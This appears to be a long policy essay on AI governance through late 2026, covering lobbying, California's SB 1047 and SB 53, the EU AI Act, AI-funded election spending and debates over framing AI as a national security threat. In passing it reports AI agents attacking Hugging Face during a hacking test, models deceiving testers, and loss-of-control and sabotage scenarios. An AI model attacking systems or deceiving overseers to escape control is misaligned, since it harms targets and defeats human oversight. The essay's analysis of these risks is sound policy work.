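Abiri shows that companies used this argument, but not that it changed the government's mind. In January 2025, before any of the companies replied, Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted that phrase in its submission. The companies may just have told officials what those officials already believed. The companies also asked for different things. Anthropic wrote about American dominance too, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, which safety researchers also wanted.

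Congress did not give the companies everything they asked for either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters had said America would lose the race with China without the ban, and Amodei had publicly opposed it. Trump has since tried to limit state regulation through executive orders, according to TVW.

### California's two bills

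In California, safety researchers and most large AI companies took opposite sides on SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with mass-casualty weapons.

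Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and two eminent AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Li had co-founded an AI company.

Anthropic instead asked for changes in July, and in August Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a planned state agency for advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of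 the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a different approach. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
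| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation |

The companies avoided the clauses that would have made them meet an outside standard. The remaining clauses mostly require large developers to publish what the leading ones were already publishing, though the state can now fine a company for breaking its own plan. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that a large company might accept such a law because it makes the company's existing practice a rule that competitors must also follow.

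The researchers still gained some influence over legislation as well as publicity. Under SB 53, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this seriously increases the risk of catastrophe. Legislators would probably not have thought of that clause without the safety literature. But the clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were in a test of hacking skills and injured nobody, so the attack may have fallen outside both definitions.

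The veto is not conclusive evidence of industry power. Newsom's stated objection was reasonable, some independent experts shared it, and he could have reached it without being lobbied. But if model size had been his main concern, he would have had little reason to sign SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The bills differed most in how much they required of companies, which suggests that the burden on industry mattered more to him than he admitted.

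### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Before ChatGPT was released, the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups asked for legal duties for the developers of these models. In 2022 OpenAI urged officials not to treat such models as high-risk in themselves. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament also argued for regulating developers directly.

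France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped this in November 2023, when they proposed relying on codes of conduct. The French company Mistral had an experienced advocate in Cédric O, a former senior official who had helped found it. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees separately mentioned that he had lobbied for a provision exempting Mistral from the rules.

Negotiators settled the main terms that December, and no group got everything it wanted:

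- Safety researchers got testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and companies had lobbied for a higher one. The preamble also mentions problems of control and "alignment with human intent".
- Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, escaped most of the paperwork unless their models posed systemic risk. This helped Mistral and Meta.
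- Publishers and artists got a duty on developers to publish a summary of their training data, which safety researchers had not made a priority.
- National governments kept military and national security uses out of the law altogether.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. The code lists loss of control among four dangers that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

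The researchers therefore obtained binding measures in Europe, and kept some control over how companies should carry them out, without anyone having to convince governments that AI threatened their survival. They did this even though companies had much better access to officials. In 2023, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held were with industry, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. It probably also helped the researchers that European legislators were already writing a product safety law, which they only had to extend, and that most of the companies that the strictest rules would bind were American. The French government, which had a national company to protect, resisted hardest.

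### The November 2026 elections

Both AI networks used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the best-known backers of Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Amodei and other supporters of AI safety funded Public First.

Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on advanced AI, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, the industry group, spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The attacks may have made him better known. Brockman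 later backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Best-known success | Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both authors of state AI bills | Bores's defeat |
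| Best-known failure | Bores's defeat | Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina |

Leading the Future's success rate is inflated because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The group took a large risk on Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and spent more than $4.1 million on her losing campaign.

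*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio, so these figures are less useful for judging the AI industry alone.

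It is even harder to say how much AI influenced votes. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Separately, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But that question combined AI with data centres, and a voter who fears higher electricity bills may not believe that AI will escape human control.

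Democrats also won control of Congress in a national swing that reached places where AI was hardly an issue. Candidates who criticised technology companies would have gained from that swing whatever their views on AI. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that promotes work on AI safety, so he had an incentive to emphasise AI's role. He still thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash.

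The elections may matter more for their effect on how politicians behave afterwards. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters' views on AI more than the industry's money. Some of the candidates the industry backed seem to agree. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

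But opponents of regulation need less support than its advocates do. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of each house to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could get 60 votes, but doubts that it could survive a veto. A company that wants to keep the present rules needs the support of only the president or 41 senators.

### When companies issue the warnings

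In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Wasil, Smith and colleagues had proposed inspectors inside AI companies two years earlier, so the idea probably came from the research community. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement more easily than it can turn away a government inspector.

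Many safety researchers work for AI companies, so the researchers and the companies influence each other. OpenAI employees helped stop a $25 million donation to an opponent of regulation, and some employees supported SB 1047 although their employers opposed it. Researchers, in turn, depend on companies for salaries, computing power and access to the best models. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), most academic computer scientists have also worked for large technology companies or taken their money at some point. Five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known paper calling for evidence-based policy did not disclose their links to industry, so such ties are not limited to people who warn of catastrophe.

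Some sceptics argue that talk of catastrophe could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. TVW quotes LeCun, who considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. Worried lawmakers know that they do not understand the technology, so they ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The sceptics' best example is Altman's testimony in May 2023, when he told senators that a new agency should license powerful models.

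The record since then mostly contradicts the claim that companies spread alarm to get strict rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill would have burdened its smaller competitors much less. By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the worry about excluding competitors made little sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train, since few competitors could afford one. SB 53 also exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties.

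A more persuasive version of the charge is that warnings help companies keep regulation voluntary. An executive who admits the danger looks responsible, gets invited to advise the government, and can offer promises in place of a law. The White House accord and the screening order of June 2026 both fit this description. But the fact that companies benefit does not show that their leaders are insincere. Amodei was worried about AI safety before he founded a company, and OpenAI now says it wants mandatory rules.

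Antitrust law may provide a better test of their motives. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI lobbied for legal protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae. Amodei's second proposal would probably need similar protection, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how fast to release products. Such an agreement would give safety researchers more time, but it would also give the leading companies relief from an expensive race and perhaps some power over newer competitors. Both groups might ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, but only the researchers have a strong reason to insist that outsiders check how the companies use it.

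## What follows when AI is framed as a security threat?

AI companies tell officials that national security is a reason to regulate them lightly. Some AI safety researchers also appeal to national security, but to ask for much more government control, while others think this framing will make a catastrophe more likely. The researchers disagree about whether a frightened government would guard the technology and slow down or hurry to get more of it than its rival.

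### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for national securitisation in *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He starts by forecasting, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, that superintelligent AI will do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used.

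Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal technology it had not invented itself. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within two years.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Any government that fears superintelligence, he says, will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower had thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building a few more, whereas a secret superintelligence programme could give a country that cheated a decisive advantage.

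He therefore wants democracies to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, but with a two-month lead it would have no time to pause. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits in return.

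In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. He doubts that regulators could keep up with a situation that changed every week, and he does not want company executives to control such a powerful weapon. He says he is mainly describing what will happen rather than recommending it, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He worries about losing control of AI, and one of the three principles in *V. Parting Thoughts* is that "we need to not screw it up", but he considers the risks manageable and rejects a pause.

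In Lawfare, Kannegieter objected that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on several leaps of faith, and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecast. Rapid progress in AI since then has weakened the first objection but not settled it.

The plan's weakest step is giving up part of the lead to work on safety. The government would have to know how far ahead it was, then let a rival that it considered a danger to freedom everywhere catch up a little. American officials did not slow down in 1944 when they learned that Germany had no bomb. The value of a lead also depends on how hard the safety problem is. A two-year lead is ample if researchers need only a few extra months to learn to control superintelligence, but if they need decades, the leading country will reach the danger first without being any better prepared.

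### Does the warning help to create the race?

About a month after the essay appeared, a critic used Nathan Sears's theory to argue that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the world he claimed to describe. On this view, officials who believe the nation must build superintelligence first to survive will race even when no rival is close. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly to a danger to everyone. Word counts are a crude test, but Aschenbrenner also wrote that the thought of China or another adversary stealing an advanced model kept him awake more than anything else.

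The critic then used Aschenbrenner's own forecasts to argue against him. If superintelligence will cost trillions of dollars, perhaps only a government that feared for its survival would pay for it. Spreading that fear would then speed up the technology's arrival and leave safety researchers less of the time they need. And if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that saw it coming might attack first, which gives both powers a reason to agree not to build it. Such an agreement might be easier to reach than the one that failed in 1946, because neither side has superintelligence yet.

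On this view, expert communities are partly responsible for how governments frame a technology. AI safety researchers have more money than the atomic scientists had, and some hold official posts, so they could use their access to present AI as a threat to humanity.

Some readers doubted that this would work. One thought political opposition was so strong that security officials offered the best hope of influencing Republicans. The critic admitted some pessimism about a second Trump administration, but replied that people shouldn't support a worse frame just because the better one was unlikely to succeed.

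The same reader also pointed out that Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response to the danger. The claim that such failure is dangerous is therefore true by definition, and we learn nothing about national securitisation from it. The critic conceded that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery", since states might act effectively without ever accepting the humanity-wide frame. The critic still has to show that national framing causes states to neglect the danger, and the evidence for that is Sears's historical cases, with all their problems.

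Another reader suggested that military and economic incentives might matter more than anyone's rhetoric. The timing supports this. The US government restricted chip sales to China in 2022, so an essay published in 2024 can hardly have started the race, though it may have encouraged people already taking part.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Aschenbrenner had predicted something close to this, but the commission was set up to look for dangers from China and could have reached the idea without him. Tegmark (2024) called the proposal a "suicide race" and a growing threat to American national security. Although he is a leading advocate of protecting humanity, he too appealed to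 national security, in his case to argue for restraint.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about spending and military importance but denies that the state must take over the research. Events up to late 2026 fit this view better than his forecast. He had named AI hacking critical systems on its own as the kind of shock that would bring the government in. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a less important target, the White House obtained voluntary promises from companies, which remained private competitors. But his deadline has not passed, and a worse incident could still prove him right.

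### When protecting one country protects others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the effect of a security frame depends more on how a government describes the threat and which measures it takes than on whom the frame is meant to protect. The two frames, which both sides of this dispute tend to treat as opposites, can lead to the same measures. If the American government makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also makes theft harder for criminals and terrorists. If it makes developers limit the help their models give with biology, or tightens checks on orders for dangerous DNA sequences, it protects people in every country a disease could reach. Governments also share an interest in preventing private groups from acquiring the means of mass violence.

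They cite biological weapons as a precedent. States first gave these weapons up for reasons of their own and then banned them by treaty, which shows that decisions made in the national interest can lead to a wider agreement. But states may not keep such an agreement, as the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty.

National securitisation becomes harmful, in their account, when a government cares more about defeating a rival than about the danger both face. It may then put AI to military use, spend ever more on development and take fewer precautions. In the worst case, a country that expected to lose might bomb its rival's data centres.

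The first two measures in the table are their examples. The other two are proposals that governments have considered or adopted, and the same reasoning applies to them.

| Measure | Why one government might want it | How it could help others | How it could feed competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | To stop a rival from copying them | Criminals cannot steal them either | Secrecy makes rivals assume the worst |
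| Limiting help with biological weapons | To protect its own population | Diseases cross borders | Rivals may suspect an exemption for military laboratories |
| Testing models for hacking ability | To protect its own networks | Developers can repair flaws in software used worldwide | A spy agency may keep the flaws for its own use |
| A crash programme to build superintelligence | To get there first | Only if the winner shows restraint | Rivals hurry or turn to sabotage |

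*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, by the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, draws a similar distinction between two races. In one, nations compete for military advantage, and in the other, humanity has to learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it. Beall wants America to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second". But both races use the same chips, models and engineers. A model that writes better code for the air force can also speed up AI research, so a government that wants to win only the first race would have to decide which uses to forbid its own laboratories.

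### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to use rivalry between states to produce restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt had chaired the national commission that warned about China, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but they thought an American rush to build it would be dangerous.

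If one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, whatever they think about AI safety. They might start by spying on it, then sabotage its training runs with covert cyber-attacks, and finally attack the power supply or the data centre itself. A government that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

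To make the stand-off more stable, they wanted governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, partly by making more chips in the United States.

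The plan does not depend on any government putting humanity first, which makes it more realistic than an appeal to common survival. The nuclear strategists behind the 1972 missile-defence treaty had the same advantage. But the United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance by photographing missile sites from satellites, and an AI project is much harder to observe. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or serving customers, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a country can demonstrate a nuclear weapon, while claims about what an AI system can do are difficult to substantiate.

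It is also unclear when a rival should act. Companies improve their models every few months, and no single step has to look like a bid for dominance. A government that waits may act too late, and one that acts early may attack an ordinary commercial product. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, which makes it closer to preventive war than to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side promised to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to do anything while peace lasted. A country that feared sabotage might hide its project or spread it over many sites, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

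Supporters can reply that sabotage need not lead to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Iran did not start a war over it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it later repaired the damage and enriched more uranium. This suggests that sabotage can delay a programme, which might be valuable if the two sides used the time to negotiate. As a last resort, the plan relies on attacking data centres, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe as an extreme danger of national securitisation. A misjudgment could therefore cause the war the plan was meant to prevent.

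### Who decides for humanity?

Hobson and Corry doubt that framing AI as a threat to humanity would be safer than framing it as a threat to national security, though critics of the national frame often assume so. The word "humanity" suggests one population with one interest, but some groups create far more of the risk than others, and some would suffer far more from it. No assembly represents everyone, so whoever claims to protect humanity also decides what it needs. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would make those decisions within the existing hierarchy of states.

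If an international body limited the size of new AI training runs, the United States and China would probably have the most influence over the limit, and might set it just above what their own companies had already built. A country without such companies would be asked to accept permanent dependence for the sake of its own survival. It might still prefer dependence to a catastrophe, but it would have good reason to question who had set the limit.

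Hobson and Corry also worry about combining the language of threats with the language of risk, because if governments treat every distant risk to humanity as an urgent threat, the emergency has no natural end. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which ensuring that nobody uses some future technology to destroy civilisation could require surveillance of the whole planet.

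This is a warning about where an idea could lead, not evidence of what governments have done with AI. While only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, limiting those models would not require surveillance of everyone. If training becomes cheap enough, inspectors would have to watch many more people, and the warning would become much more relevant.

### Safety words and safety standards

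Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, discuss a different shift of power, from legislatures to people who work on AI. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate a danger and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Because he gave a specific number, anyone could argue that it was too high.

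They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers may have to show that a protective device fails no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers have proposed safety cases to show, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or what chance of one is acceptable.

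Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military officials might see familiar terms and assume that a product meets the usual standard. A general test of a model's abilities cannot show that it will pick the right targets in smoke or resist an enemy who has tampered with its data. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of an arms race encourages officials to accept the weaker tests, which could make the country less secure. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because companies keep their methods secret and the armed forces classify how they use the models.

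Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is most persuasive about military purchases, where officials know what the system has to do and can test whether it does it. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because nobody can measure the failure rate of systems that do not yet exist, and a general-purpose model may do harm in a setting its developer never planned for. Khlaaf and Myers West call such risks speculative, but they wrote before the attack on Hugging Face. They also group safety organisations with companies that want to sell to the military, although many safety researchers want slower development and fewer military uses. Still, researchers who ask governments to accept or reject a 1 per cent chance of disaster are making a political choice on other people's behalf.

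### Could ordinary regulation do the same work?

Governments can adopt many of the measures that safety researchers want without treating AI as a security threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order with what governments already require of drug companies and aircraft makers. California's SB 53 and the European AI Act also impose safety duties on AI developers through ordinary legislation. Ordinary laws have the advantage that courts can review them and legislators can amend them when the evidence changes. An emergency measure may take effect sooner, but a new president can often cancel it just as quickly.

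The argument is weaker for the strictest measures. No legislature has used ordinary law to stop companies from training more capable models, and a legislature that saw AI as a normal industry would have little reason to. Aschenbrenner also points out that most companies cannot protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. But his conclusion that the government must run the project does not follow. Intelligence agencies already warn banks and power companies about foreign hackers, and these companies remain private firms under civilian regulators.

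His objection about speed is more serious. If AI systems began to improve themselves within weeks, a regulator that needed two years to write a rule would be useless. A legislature could prepare by giving a civilian agency the power to halt a training run for, say, thirty days, with a court reviewing any extension. Lawmakers would have to agree on the trigger before the emergency, which is difficult, but they could at least debate it in public.

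Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour managing AI as a risk and gradually returning it to normal politics. They admit that under this approach people may come to feel permanently insecure and start to police themselves, even without an enemy or an emergency. Parliament can reduce that danger by reviewing the rules regularly and dropping those that prove unnecessary.

### What becomes of open debate?

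The researchers in Aschenbrenner's project would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave. These restrictions would make spying harder, but also make it harder for a researcher to warn the public. In 2026, METR was free to publish its findings about OpenAI's agents, and Daniel Kokotajlo was free to tell senators in an open hearing why he distrusted safety tests. If the same work had been classified, METR would have needed official permission to publish, and Kokotajlo might have had to speak behind closed doors.

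Experts inside a secret government AI project could still advise the officials in charge, perhaps with better information than they have now. But they would depend on those officials for access, as J. Robert Oppenheimer did before he lost his clearance. Outside experts could no longer check their claims, so a minister who received bad advice would be less likely to find out. Companies already keep many secrets, and a government project might at least answer to a few legislators with clearance. That would be an improvement only if those legislators had their own technical advisers and could stop the work.

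Not all information needs the same protection. A stolen set of weights gives a rival the system itself, while people who read a report that the system deceived its testers mainly learn to be careful. Some reports fall in between, such as one that explains exactly how a model broke into a bank. Before they accept clearances, researchers who want help from security agencies could ask for laws that make these distinctions and give them a right to take their concerns to legislators. They will have less bargaining power once the agencies can run the tests themselves.
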